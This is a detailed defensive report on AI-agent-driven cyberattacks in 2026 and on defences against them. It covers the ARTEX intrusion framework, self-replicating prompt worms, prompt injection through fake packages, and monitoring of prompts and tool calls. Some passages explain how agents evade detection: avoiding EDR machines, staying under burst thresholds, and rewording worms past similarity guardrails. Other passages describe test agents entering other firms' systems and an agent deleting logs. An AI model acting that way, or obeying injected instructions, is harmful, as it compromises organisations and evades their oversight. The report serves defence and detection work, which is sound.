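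#### ConnectWise and its customers

ConnectWise sells software that IT service companies use to look after their customers' systems. *ConnectWise Shuts Off Cloud Services* (Palmer, 2026) reported on 19 October that the company had taken its Cloud Backup, SaaS Security and Cloud Management services offline and was investigating whether attackers had used stolen tokens to gain full access to its clients' Microsoft 365 environments.

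Two days later, Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) identified the attacker as Storm-0940, Microsoft's label for a group backed by the Chinese state. The group abused the credentials that ConnectWise's backup application used to access customers' data. Because these were non-human identities, the attackers did not have to trick any of the customers' employees. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Links ConnectWise Cloud Backup Compromise to AI-Assisted Attacks* (2026) adds that Storm-0940 had been using ARTEX since at least September to automate attacks on hundreds of organisations, in fields from aerospace to finance.

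The group used the stolen identities to try to sign in to more than 2,250 Microsoft 365 tenants, which are individual customers' separate areas within the service. Headlines at the time misreported all 2,250 as hacked, according to WindowsForum's *Storm-0940 Used ConnectWise Apps to Target 2,250 Microsoft 365 Tenants, Microsoft Says* (2026). The first version of the FBI's notice also said the compromise had enabled access to the tenants. The later version, which appears in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), mentions only attempted sign-ins.

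Some attempts seem to have worked. Coker (2026) reports in Infosecurity Magazine that Microsoft saw the attackers active in multiple ConnectWise customers' environments. A customer on the list of 2,250 would still have to check its own sign-in records to learn whether the attackers had got in.

#### One operator, more than 200 organisations

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a different group linked to China, which used ARTEX with DeepSeek and a second commercial model. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026), a summary of the case, reports that the campaign reached more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days, starting on 17 October, or around 18 new organisations a day.

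A human operator directed the agents, which worked in a hierarchy and shared what they learned. When one route was blocked, they tried another. They also avoided computers running endpoint detection and response (EDR), security software that watches for suspicious activity on individual machines. In one intrusion, planning alone used about 1.4 billion input tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. That many tokens would be expensive at a frontier provider's prices, which may help explain why attackers prefer cheap models.

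#### Stolen access to AI models

Some attackers use AI models at someone else's expense. Greig reports that Amazon's security researchers found groups linked to China that used ARTEX to steal credentials for AI models. The groups then used the stolen credentials to run models that helped them search for more. In another campaign, attackers used live deepfake video to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges.

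An organisation with many AI services has many such keys. Brackwater's chatbot holds one for supplier C's API, and each coding agent has credentials for supplier B. If an attacker stole the chatbot's key, the first sign might be an unusually high bill. Supplier C might also see an attack on another company coming from Brackwater's account.

### Familiar techniques at higher speed

ARTEX's methods are mostly old. The FBI lists weaknesses such as poor administrator passwords, passwords left in a website's code, web services that required no login, and vulnerability to SQL injection, a 1990s technique for slipping database commands into an input field. Once inside, attackers installed remote-control programs that anyone can download. In at least one intrusion, their agents listed more than 110,000 entries from a directory of an organisation's users and computers.

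ARTEX is particularly good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals, employee apps and services that business units built for themselves. Business units often add AI services on their own too, so Brackwater's security team may never have examined the chatbot or the self-hosted model.

Existing defences stopped some of the activity. The FBI says that endpoint protection blocked attempts to move to domain controllers, the servers that check employees' logins. But the agents also listed Windows computers without CrowdStrike's sensor, so good protection on most machines may just have led them to target the others.

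The main change is the speed of intrusions. Some ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting an organisation to gaining privileged (administrator-level) access in under three hours. The FBI doesn't say how many did, so three hours is better read as a fast case than as an average. The agents are also noisy, and the FBI expects their traffic to set off alerts, but the attackers may have what they want before anyone has dealt with them.

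Google investigated another fast attack that did not rely on ARTEX. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes how an apparently financially motivated attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and built a framework there from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions for agents. The framework compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours, and its agents fixed technical problems and changed internet addresses without an operator. Even if the withdrawal of ARTEX had worked, it would not have removed the threat, because a capable attacker can assemble something similar from ordinary tools.

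These times aren't directly comparable with the five days the laboratory network worm took to reach half of its targets, because an ARTEX operator can choose a stronger model, pick promising targets and stop once the agents have found the data.

### From one tool to a class of tools

ARTEX is the most widely deployed framework of its kind, but The Hacker News names several others that work similarly, including PentAGI, CyberStrikeAI, Cairn and HexStrike AI. The security firm ReversingLabs examined 184 builds from 11 modified copies of ARTEX and found agents that replaced blocked internet addresses within minutes. Blocking one address or searching for one tool's name would miss much of this activity.

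Google's reports over the year show the same development. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were increasingly using AI for reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development, and called some of its findings early indicators. In May it described AI use on an industrial scale. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published at the end of October, covers highly automated intrusions. According to the report, only the more advanced attackers were beginning to move from simple prompting to agents in September. By mid-November, the group judged that this activity had crossed a significant threshold.

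Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that used AI agents in 2025, and by 2026 the tools for such attacks had become free and easy to obtain. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Google's chief analyst John Hultquist assumes that every attacker now uses AI in some way. He may well be right, but his assumption is little help in estimating how many attackers run agents, because it also covers criminals who only have a chatbot correct the spelling in a phishing email.

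Researchers at Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a similar pattern in their own cases. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns in which attackers used autonomous agents to automate intrusions across several platforms, including reconnaissance, collecting credentials and moving between systems. The attackers relied on standard tools, but their agents left distinctive traces. This is fairly encouraging for defenders, because the traces give them something extra to look for.

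#### The FBI's announcement of 5 December

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) extended the November warning about ARTEX to AI-driven attacks in general, describing ARTEX as one example of a broader shift. Since at least October, attackers have run AI-driven campaigns against organisations worldwide, including governments and law enforcement.

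Agents are detectable because they make decisions faster than people do, quickly change requests that fail, and use new credentials as soon as they find them. An ARTEX attack may also create several accounts within seconds or leave the word "artex" in file names and in user agents, the labels programs use to identify themselves to websites. Attackers can easily change these labels, and some choose reassuring words such as "authorized". The FBI also listed 102 internet addresses, but Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, notes that cloud providers reassign addresses, so a company should check each one before blocking it.

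The files the FBI found on attackers' servers again point to known methods. They included scripts for listing an organisation's websites, testing its login pages and trying common passwords against many accounts.

#### How often these attacks happen

Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI named no victims or culprits in December. Skinner also reports that CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks using automated AI tools against federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) adds that Switzerland's national cyber security centre has confirmed five attacks involving AI agents.

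These figures don't show what share of all intrusions involve AI agents. Five confirmed cases in one country could mean that such attacks are rare there, or that investigators can seldom prove an agent was involved. Many of the larger numbers come from companies that sell security products, and they aren't comparable because some count consoles while others count organisations targeted or attempted sign-ins. Still, it is reasonable to conclude that attacks with AI agents now occur regularly and that they increased during autumn 2026.

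### People with agents, and prompts that spread alone

So far, a person has typically picked the targets, set the goal and supervised, while agents did most of the remaining work. ThreatRoundup describes the campaigns in the FBI's December announcement this way, and CrowdStrike's case also fits. Even a framework that needs little supervision has needed a person to direct it at a target. Exceptions include the AI developers' test agents that entered other companies' systems in 2026, but no criminal or spy was behind those.

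As of early December 2026, no self-replicating prompt is known to have spread between organisations at scale. Shai-Hulud 2.0 and Mini Shai-Hulud did spread by themselves, but as program code rather than as prompts. ARTEX can use stolen credentials to move from one victim to another, but it does so from the attacker's server and does not turn the victims' assistants into new carriers.

The FBI warns in its December announcement that attackers can hide prompts in emails, invoices and customer tickets to trick an organisation's AI tools into unauthorised actions. But the warning is part of its advice on protection, and the indicators from the campaigns concern scanning, logins and passwords. The warning is therefore better evidence that the weakness is recognised than that attackers are widely exploiting it.

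Attackers may have had little reason to use self-replicating prompts while weak passwords and forgotten portals still let them in. Such a prompt also has to get past suppliers' controls on assistants that the attacker can't inspect. An attacker using ARTEX can see what fails and try something else.

Small outbreaks may also have gone unnoticed. A large one would probably have attracted attention, because employees and customers would have received strange messages or other people's private data. But a prompt that passed through three or four assistants and then stopped spreading might leave traces only in prompt logs, which many organisations don't keep.

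## The case for established security practice, carried out faster

If most attackers get in through weak passwords and forgotten portals, the obvious response is to fix those sooner. CISA took this position in its alert of 30 November 2026, writing that agentic offensive frameworks "do not change the tactics, techniques, and procedures" of attackers, or the vulnerabilities they target. The frameworks increase the speed and scale of attacks, so attackers reach more organisations and try more routes into each one.

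Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had made the same argument six days earlier in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), after a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. "AI does not make established cyber security controls obsolete," it wrote, as quoted in Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The NCSC had seen no new weaknesses, and the tools the AI agents ran gave a typical attacker no new capability. It wrote that nearly everything it had seen "can be prevented by implementing cyber security best practice".

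AI agents make basic security practice more urgent. An organisation could once leave a key in old code for years, because few attackers would spend the time to look for it. An agent can try every address and password it finds with little effort, and may find that key in minutes. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, lists the weaknesses the NCSC saw attackers use, including credentials in code repositories, default passwords and services with no login.

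The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026) also argues that agentic AI makes established practices more important, and *Frontier AI* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, recommends effective security controls as the best defence against newly discovered flaws. Even the strongest models tend to use the easiest route into a system. When models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during tests in summer 2026, most got in by basic means such as exposed credentials, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

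Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) supports the view with observations from more than 625,000 customers. Sophos sells security monitoring and incident response, so it profits if customers believe such services still work. Its best evidence is a case from May 2026, in which an attacker had about a dozen AI agents write malware and test it against three security products. The agents produced nearly 80 modules and did weeks of work in days. Sophos recognised every component. It reports some, but limited, evidence of entirely new attack types, and admits that AI often leaves no trace in telemetry.

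Google calls the same attacks "a new paradigm of machine-speed intrusions". This is partly a difference of wording, but speed alone can defeat a defence. For example, a team that reads its alerts each morning could catch an intrusion that takes a week but would miss one that takes three hours.

### How each measure interrupts an automated intrusion

An agent can attack only what it can reach, so CISA starts with removing systems from the internet. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026) warns that these tools can pick targets by what is exposed and vulnerable, so being small or obscure is little protection. If Brackwater moved an old supplier portal behind its company login, an agent scanning the internet would no longer find it.

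Patching closes known flaws in the systems that remain, but no team can install every update at once. The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" as AI uncovers old flaws in quick succession. Teams therefore have to rank patches by risk, starting with flaws attackers already exploit in internet-facing systems. A CISA directive of June 2026 requires US federal agencies to fix the highest-risk flaws within three days.

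Three days may still be too slow. According to Sophos, attackers exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, software that passes requests to several model providers, within 36 hours of the flaw being announced. They targeted databases that held the providers' keys. For a company with many AI services, one unpatched gateway like this could expose the keys to all of them. When a patch has to wait, CISA suggests disconnecting the system or protecting it another way.

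Phishing-resistant sign-in replaces the password with a physical security key or a passkey, which works only on the genuine site. The agent then has no password to guess, and a fake login page can't collect anything useful. CISA also wants organisations to switch off older sign-in methods, since an agent that tries every route will find any that still accepts a password. But software can't physically tap a security key, so this does little to protect non-human identities like those that attackers abused in the ConnectWise case.

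Least privilege, which means giving each account only the access it needs, matters more for these identities. With it, a stolen token gives access to one folder rather than the whole company. Network segmentation similarly limits which machines can connect to each other. An agent that has taken over a laptop in the sales office may hold a valid password for the factory's servers but have no connection to them. The laboratory network had no such barriers, which is one reason the worm spread so far.

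Investigators need logs to find out how far an intrusion went. According to the Canadian advisory, agents can erase evidence in the same automated run that carries out the intrusion. If each machine sends its logs to a separate platform as it writes them, an attacker with full control of the machine can delete only the local copy. The attacker can still switch off further logging, so CISA also advises teams to look for disabled security tools.

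This advice is familiar, and many organisations have failed to follow it for years. Following it quickly is harder still. Sophos describes a customer's process in which AI recommends containment within minutes, but the fix then needs a change ticket and a maintenance window, and can take up to 48 hours. CISA wants organisations to approve containment actions in advance, which would remove some of that delay. In Zurier (2026), *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, Louis Eichenbaum of the security firm ColorTokens points out that a rural hospital or water utility may have nobody watching alerts overnight, and he wants the government to help pay for shared monitoring. Without something like that, the advice mostly helps organisations that were already fairly well defended.

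### Detecting a burst of activity

Agents make far more attempts than people do, and a defender can count attempts without knowing whether AI is involved. Burst detection works like this:

1. The security team chooses something to count on one system, such as sign-in attempts or connections to other machines.
2. It measures the normal rate over several weeks. Each system needs its own baseline, because a backup server may open more connections in a minute than a receptionist's laptop does all day.
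3. It sets a threshold well above the normal variation.
4. The SIEM keeps a running count, for example over the past 60 minutes, and raises an alert when the count passes the threshold.

Suppose Brackwater has a distributor portal that still accepts passwords. It receives an average of 40 sign-in attempts an hour, day and night, with a standard deviation of 10. The team sets the threshold at 100, which is six standard deviations above the average. An attacker has 12,000 stolen username and password pairs and wants to try them all.

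| Attacker's pace | Hourly total, with normal traffic | Time to try all 12,000 | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per second | More than 12,000 | 10 minutes | After about 3 seconds |
| 5 per minute | 340 | 40 hours | After about 12 minutes |
| 60 per hour | 100 | 200 hours, or just over 8 days | None at the average rate |
| 30 per hour | 70 | 400 hours, or nearly 17 days | None at the average rate |

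The fastest attacker sets off the alert almost at once but finishes ten minutes later, so the alert prevents little unless it triggers an immediate response. The NCSC recommends rate limits on accounts, API tokens and sessions. A per-account limit wouldn't help here, because the attacker tries each account only once. A limit on the whole portal would help, but it could also lock out genuine distributors during the attack.

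An attacker can stay at the threshold by slowing to 60 attempts an hour, but work that took ten minutes would then take more than eight days. The attacker would have to go even slower in practice, because normal traffic varies and they can't see the threshold. During those days, Brackwater might learn of the stolen passwords and change them. Evasion therefore works, but the attacker gives up the speed that made the agents so dangerous.

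The attacker can keep the same scale by working on many companies at once. At 60 attempts an hour against each of 200 companies, the attacker still makes 12,000 attempts an hour, and no single company sees a burst. This is a weakness in the argument from speed, because CISA's alert describes an increase in both speed and scale.

Brackwater could lower its threshold, but it would get more false alarms. If it tracked 1,000 such counts and each crossed its threshold by chance in one hour out of a thousand, the team would get 24 false alarms a day. The problem is worse for detectors that judge single events. Sophos estimates that only about one event in ten billion leads to an investigation that remains critical after human review. At that rate, a detector that wrongly flagged one harmless event in a thousand would raise about ten million false alarms for each real threat.

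Sophos reduced 11.8 trillion events from two weeks to 81,573 serious alerts, fewer than 50 per organisation, by combining many detectors and filters. A company of Brackwater's size could hardly build such a system itself and would probably have to buy it as a service, which Sophos sells.

### Whether attacks will stay noisy and familiar

Burst detection suits the frameworks of 2026 because they are noisy. The NCSC warns that this may change if developers of future frameworks prioritize stealth, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security thinks AI-enabled attacks will probably become more targeted and harder to detect. Kraprayoon, Staes-Polet and colleagues, in *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, also expect a gap between how well defenders can detect agents and how well they can detect traditional attacks.

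Some AI agents are already hard to distinguish from staff. Control Risks' *The agentic shift* describes attackers who connected Claude Code to ordinary tools and issued commands through legitimate interfaces, often with high privileges. Much of that activity would look routine to a security team, because most monitoring is built to detect unusual programs or traffic and is much worse at recognising when normal tools are being used for an unusual purpose.

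CISA's statement that attackers use the same vulnerabilities describes autumn 2026 well, but the weaknesses may not stay familiar either. On 1 December 2026, the day after CISA's alert, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had solved the hardest simulated network built by Britain's AI Security Institute. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the network contained no planted flaw, so the models had to find their own way in.

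A team can't patch a flaw that the supplier doesn't know about. Reduced exposure, least privilege and network segmentation still help because they don't depend on knowing the flaw. The NCSC therefore responded to the result by repeating its existing advice with a shorter timescale, telling organisations to expose less to the internet and patch within hours.

### A prompt that arrives by ordinary email

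A self-replicating prompt is harder for established practice to stop, because the attacker doesn't have to break in. Suppose one reaches Brackwater in an email. The mail server has to accept messages from strangers, and no software update removes the model's general tendency to follow injected text. The mail assistant is already signed in, and a security key would only confirm that the assistant belongs to the right employee. The assistant's reply then leaves through a permitted account and crosses network segments like any other mail.

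Counting messages may not reveal a worm. Morris II copied itself into replies that employees were sending anyway, so the number of emails would stay the same. A worm that sent many extra emails could set off a burst alert, but one that spread slowly through ordinary replies might not trigger any of the alerts described above.

Attackers have already used injected text to steal credentials, and they delivered it by an old method, fake software packages. Sophos describes a campaign called SANDWORM_MODE, in which at least 19 packages imitated genuine developer tools. Once installed, they connected the developer's AI assistant to a malicious tool server, and hidden instructions made the assistant use the access the developer had given it to collect login keys and cloud credentials. A careful review of new packages could have stopped the attack before installation.

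Supporters of established practice can reply that worms made of prompts seem to be rare, while intrusions that use offensive frameworks already happen regularly. Small worm outbreaks may have gone unnoticed. Even so, if Brackwater had one free week for security work, it should probably spend it securing portals and passwords.

They can also reply that least privilege limits the harm even when nobody detects the worm. Guidance from the NCSC and its partners warns against giving agents overly broad access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The NCSC has since urged organisations to run agents under human supervision in sandboxes, closed environments with few connections to other systems, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Sophos suggests keeping credentials in a separate program, so that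 an agent can request an action without having access to them. If Brackwater's mail assistant could search only its user's mailbox, an infected reply would leak that person's mail rather than the whole department's.

This reply is good on damage but weaker on spread. A mail assistant has to read and write mail, and a mail worm needs only those two permissions. An infected agent can also get around its own limits through a more powerful agent, as in Zha and Wang's tests. Brackwater would have to consider what its connected agents can do together, which is much harder than checking each one. Sophos itself advises treating memory writes and handoffs between agents as security events, and CISA's measures include neither.

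The disagreement depends largely on what share of AI-driven incidents cause harm without setting off a conventional alert, which nobody knows. To estimate it, investigators would need organisations that follow CISA's list and also record prompts and tool calls. For every incident over a year or so, they could check whether a conventional alert came before the data left or the attack reached another system. If it nearly always did, monitoring the AI layer would add little. If many incidents showed up only in the prompts and tool calls, established practice would be insufficient even if carried out faster.

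A single worm that crossed between two well-defended companies would prove that the gap exists but would not show how often it matters. Brackwater can test its own systems for the gap without waiting for a worm. If its suppliers agree, it could email itself a harmless test instruction, follow it from one service to the next, and check whether it triggers any alerts.

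## The case for monitoring prompts, memory and tool calls

If Brackwater emailed itself that harmless test instruction, its SIEM would probably again show one assistant summarising one email. People who want to monitor the AI layer argue that the team needs to know what the model read, wrote and did next. Ordinary security tools rarely collect this information.

Monitoring prompts, memory and tool calls has some official support. In May 2026, ASD's ACSC, Australia's national cyber security centre, and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which recommends monitoring all of an agent's operations, including its internal steps. In one of its examples, an attacker compromises a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The audit logs look legitimate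 because the agent has permission to do both.

The six agencies want organisations to handle AI security within their existing frameworks, and don't present this monitoring as an alternative to established practice. One of the six, CISA, later wrote that offensive frameworks don't change attackers' techniques. The disagreement is mostly about how much of its limited time a company should spend on extra records.

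### The records that ordinary tools miss

A team can't collect records from an agent it doesn't know about, so it needs an inventory listing each agent's owner, supplier, permissions and credentials. The six agencies recommend regularly comparing this inventory with the agents that are running, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't on it.

Many organisations would find AI agents they don't know about. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. In the past year, 82% had discovered previously unknown agents, although 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents. The unknown agents were found most often in internal scripts and automation (51%) and on language model platforms (47%).

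In the survey, 82% of respondents had discovered agents they hadn't known about. This has been widely summarised as showing that 82% of enterprises have unknown agents, which slightly overstates the result because those agents had already been found. Token Security, which sells tools for finding agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Even so, 41% of respondents had discovered unknown agents more than once, which suggests that a list made once soon goes out of date. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, so some old agents probably still have working credentials.

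For each agent on the list, the team would need five further kinds of record:

- the prompts it receives and the outputs it produces
- the source of each text it retrieves, such as a particular email or web page
- every write to its persistent memory, including changes to its own rules files
- every tool call, with the result
- the identity behind each action, meaning both the agent and the person or program it was acting for

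The last of these is often missing. In another survey, the Cloud Security Alliance found that more than two thirds of organisations can't clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. If a mail assistant sends messages through an employee's account, the log may list only the employee as the sender. The agencies therefore want every agent to have its own identity and keys.

An agent should also be unable to change these records. The agencies give the example of an agent that installs software updates and can write almost anywhere. When an insider asks it to apply a patch and tidy up the firewall logs, it deletes the logs. The agencies recommend running agents where they can't write to the logs and holding any request to delete a log until a person has approved it.

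### Linking the records with a trace number

Records from four services are hard to use if nobody can tell which ones belong together. Distributed tracing, which software teams already use to find faults, gives each chain of work a random trace number. Each service records its step, called a span, with the trace number, the span's own number, and the number of the span that caused it. A SIEM can then rebuild the chain even if the records come from different suppliers' software.

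This works only if each service passes the number on. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools, has an accepted convention that reserves three fields in a tool call for this purpose, but support can be partial. According to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, MCP's Ruby software kit leaves the three fields untouched, but developers have to connect them to a tracing system themselves.

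The services also need to use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for telemetry, has been writing conventions for generative AI. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes fields for the agent, the conversation and the data source. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that successive releases of the conventions added MCP calls, then retrieval, then workflows.

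The conventions aren't finished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) explains that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026. On 21 August they still had Development status there, with no official release. Field names can therefore change, and one release had already replaced the field for the model's provider with a new one. A detection rule that searched for the old name would stop finding anything after an update.

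A security team could also adopt the conventions and still have no prompts to examine. The fields for message text are opt-in because prompts often contain personal or confidential data. Wang notes that the event designed to carry the text isn't available in every programming language yet.

Some suppliers have started to export traces. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic added OpenTelemetry export in October as a public beta, covering the Messages API, Anthropic's managed agents and its software development kits.

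#### Where the trace breaks

The injection that went from Brackwater's chatbot to a coding agent moved to a new supplier twice, and a trace number would be lost both times. Those are the points investigators most need to see. The chatbot could start a trace and pass its number to the ticket software, but the ticket then leaves as an ordinary email. The number reaches supplier A's assistant only if someone adds it to the email header and the assistant reads it there. A developer then pastes the assistant's summary into a coding agent, which starts a new trace.

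Persistent memory causes a similar break, because a later session has a new trace. Each memory entry should therefore include the number of the trace that created it. Outsiders can send false trace numbers, so it is safer to start a new trace when a message enters the company and record the outside number separately.

Tracing is still useful inside each service and between services that use MCP. Elsewhere, investigators have to match records by time and text.

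### Comparing what a model reads with what it writes

A self-replicating prompt has to appear in both the model's input and its output, which gives defenders something to look for. Cohen and colleagues, who built Morris II, also built a guardrail that searches for such copies. They named it the Virtual Donkey, after a weapon in the video game *Worms*. It works like this:

1. The assistant drafts a message, using the current email and several older ones as background.
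2. The guardrail compares the draft with each of those emails and calculates three similarity scores. One measures exact word sequences in common, another allows for small variations, and the third finds the longest run of words that appear in the same order, even with gaps.
3. It keeps the highest value of each score and passes the three values to a small statistical classifier.
4. If the result is above a threshold, the guardrail warns the user, who decides whether to send the message.

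This is cheap and fast because it needs no second call to a model. Cohen and colleagues considered having another model judge every message, but thought it would cost too much and cause delays. They also considered storing only emails from known senders. That would give the assistant less information, and a worm's second hop usually comes from a colleague, whose emails would still be stored.

The guardrail caught every worm and raised false alarms on 1.5% of harmless emails. Cohen and colleagues then tested it on worms with other purposes, worms with different jailbreaks (text that gets a model to ignore its rules), and the emails the US State Department released from Hillary Clinton's time in office.

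| Test | Worms caught at the default threshold | False alarms at the default threshold | False alarms when the threshold is set to catch every worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original worm, Enron emails | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Worm that makes the assistant write like a cowboy | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Worm that adds a phishing link | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
| Worm that adds advertising | 99.9% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
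| Worms with 20 other jailbreaks | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
| Original worm, Clinton emails | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

The 1.5% false-alarm rate is less reliable than it looks, because it represents only about 22 false alarms in about 1,500 harmless emails and the guardrail was tested on the same worm text it had trained on. The Clinton emails are probably a better guide to how it would perform on a company's mail that it has never seen. On those emails, it missed about one worm in 16 and wrongly flagged about one harmless email in eight.

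The results in the last column look very poor, but they may partly reflect how Cohen and colleagues labelled the replies. They labelled every reply as malicious if the worm was among the emails the model had read. If the model ignored the worm and wrote a normal reply, the guardrail was right to let it through, but they counted this as a miss. Still, defenders should not expect to catch every worm at a tolerable false-alarm rate.

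The guardrail also has weaknesses that these tests didn't measure. AgentWorm could spread through a link or the name of an add-on, and so few copied words might not raise the guardrail's scores much. A worm that models reword at every hop would be harder to match, and the guardrail can't detect an injection that steals data without copying itself. Cohen and colleagues didn't test attackers who know how the guardrail works, and they accept that it may be vulnerable to them. They present it as a way to make attacks harder, which seems fair.

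### Following untrusted text back out of memory

Zha and Wang also designed RTW-A, a defence against their worms. Agents routinely write notes, read notes and send messages, so none of these steps looks suspicious on its own. RTW-A therefore interrupts the sequence in which outside text goes into a file, returns to the model and leads to a risky action.

The defence belongs in the runtime, the software that runs the agent and carries out its tool calls. The runtime labels text from outside as untrusted, along with everything the model writes after reading it, and the model can't remove the label. The runtime won't load a labelled file into the model while the agent can take high-risk actions, such as sending messages, running commands or changing its own memory. Another program may still check the file if it returns only something limited, like an error code.

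Rules files are read-only while the agent is running, and only an administrator can change them. The model may suggest new memories, but the runtime loads them later only if they have a fixed format, an approved source, a limited scope, little authority and an expiry date. A customer's preferred delivery day might qualify, but an instruction to forward every invoice would not.

The model has to read some outside text, such as new email. After that, the agent can still summarise or classify, but the runtime blocks high-risk actions or requires approval for them.

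In tests on one of the three frameworks, the defence blocked every attack that Zha and Wang had demonstrated. They report that ordinary work continued, but give no false-alarm rate, number of trials or measure of delay. They also prove that no attacker's text can complete the sequence. The proof assumes that the runtime controls every relevant read and every risky action, that labels survive between sessions, that the system starts clean, and that only something outside the model can clear a label. These assumptions are hard to meet with software that a company has bought and can't modify.

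The defence may also be too strict for some jobs. A mail assistant reads messages from strangers all day, so under these rules it could hardly ever send anything without approval. If employees had to approve 20 messages a day, they would probably start approving them without reading them. The defence is much better suited to an agent that mostly works on internal files.

A company could start by using the labels only to raise alerts. If an agent retrieved untrusted text from memory and then sent a message or ran a command, the runtime would record the sequence and alert the security team. The alerts would not stop an attack, but they would show how often normal work follows the same pattern, a figure the study lacks.

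### Hunting for programs that call a model

Malware such as PROMPTSTEAL leaves different evidence because it is an ordinary program that has to contact a model. Commercial models normally require an API key, and the malware's code may contain one. Many providers' keys have a recognisable format, so a scanner can search files for them. The malware also needs prompts, so a scanner can look for those too, for instance a request for system commands in a file presented as a PDF viewer.

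Defenders can also look for unexpected traffic to model services. At Brackwater, developers' laptops should connect to supplier B and the web server to supplier C, so a receptionist's computer that contacts Hugging Face is worth investigating. This works only if the inventory shows which programs should use which services. The traffic is usually encrypted, so the network log shows where a request went but not what it contained.

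An attacker can disguise the key and the prompt, or download both after the program starts. The attacker can also hide the connection to the model by sending the requests through their own server. To catch malware like QUIETVAULT, which used the victim's own AI tools, a team would need records of the prompts those tools received.

No one seems to have published detection and false-alarm rates for this kind of hunting that could be compared with the guardrail's. Even if someone had, one company's rates would be a poor guide to another's, because a model key in a program is unusual at an accountancy firm but normal at a software company.

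### Ten worms in a million messages

Like the detectors Sophos runs, the guardrail has to find very rare attacks among harmless activity. Suppose assistants write 1,000,000 messages and 10 of them contain a worm. A guardrail that catches all 10 and wrongly flags 1.5% of the rest raises about 15,000 false alarms, so only about 1 alarm in 1,500 is real. In Cohen and colleagues' test, 98.5% of alarms would have been real at the same error rates, because half of the emails contained the worm.

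At the rates for the Clinton emails, the guardrail would catch about nine worms and raise 123,000 false alarms, so roughly 1 alarm in 13,000 would be real.

If each of Brackwater's 900 employees sent 20 assisted messages a day, the company would send a million messages in about 11 weeks. At a 1.5% false-alarm rate, there would be 270 false alarms every working day and a real one about once a week. Checking them at two minutes each would take nine hours a day. The guardrail avoids this by warning the user instead of the security team, so each employee would see a false warning every three or four days. Most employees would never see a real one, and they would soon learn to click past the warnings.

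An alarm is more likely to be real as a worm spreads. With 1,000 worms in the million messages, about 1 alarm in 16 would be real. The alarms are therefore least useful at the start of an outbreak, when stopping it would be easiest.

#### Requiring a match in several services

A team can cut false alarms by acting only when several services flag the same text. If every message passed through each service and their errors were independent, a second service would wrongly flag 1.5% of the 15,000 false alarms from the first, leaving 225.

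The errors probably won't be independent. Newsletters, legal disclaimers and ticket templates pass through many services and contain text that assistants copy for good reasons. Detectors with the same design are also likely to make the same mistakes. The last column below is based on an illustrative assumption that 30% of false alarms recur in the next service.

| Services that must flag the same text | False alarms per million if errors are independent | False alarms per million if 30% recur |
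|---|---|---|
| One | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Two | 225 | 4,500 |
| Three | About 3 | 1,350 |

The method still helps in the worse case, but far less than the simple multiplication suggests. A team could reduce the overlap by ignoring text that has circulated harmlessly for months. It should exempt only exact matches, because an attacker could add instructions to a familiar disclaimer. It could also require that the text arrived from outside before it appeared in the second service.

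Waiting for a second service to detect a worm means the worm has already spread before the alert. It also misses more worms, because if each service independently catches 90% of them, both will catch only 81%. Rewording may also hide the match between services, unless the worm spreads by a link or an add-on's name.

### What Brackwater could record

Brackwater can't match text between services yet because it holds text only from the chatbot. The table shows what Brackwater could collect using its own staff, with no changes by the suppliers.

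| Record | Mail assistant (supplier A) | Coding agents (supplier B) | Customer chatbot (supplier C's API) | Self-hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | **No logs from supplier** | **No logs from supplier** | Already in the customer service database | Yes, once the engineers turn on logging |
| Sources of retrieved text | **No logs from supplier** | Partly, from commands that open files | Yes, with changes to its code | Yes, with changes to the search software |
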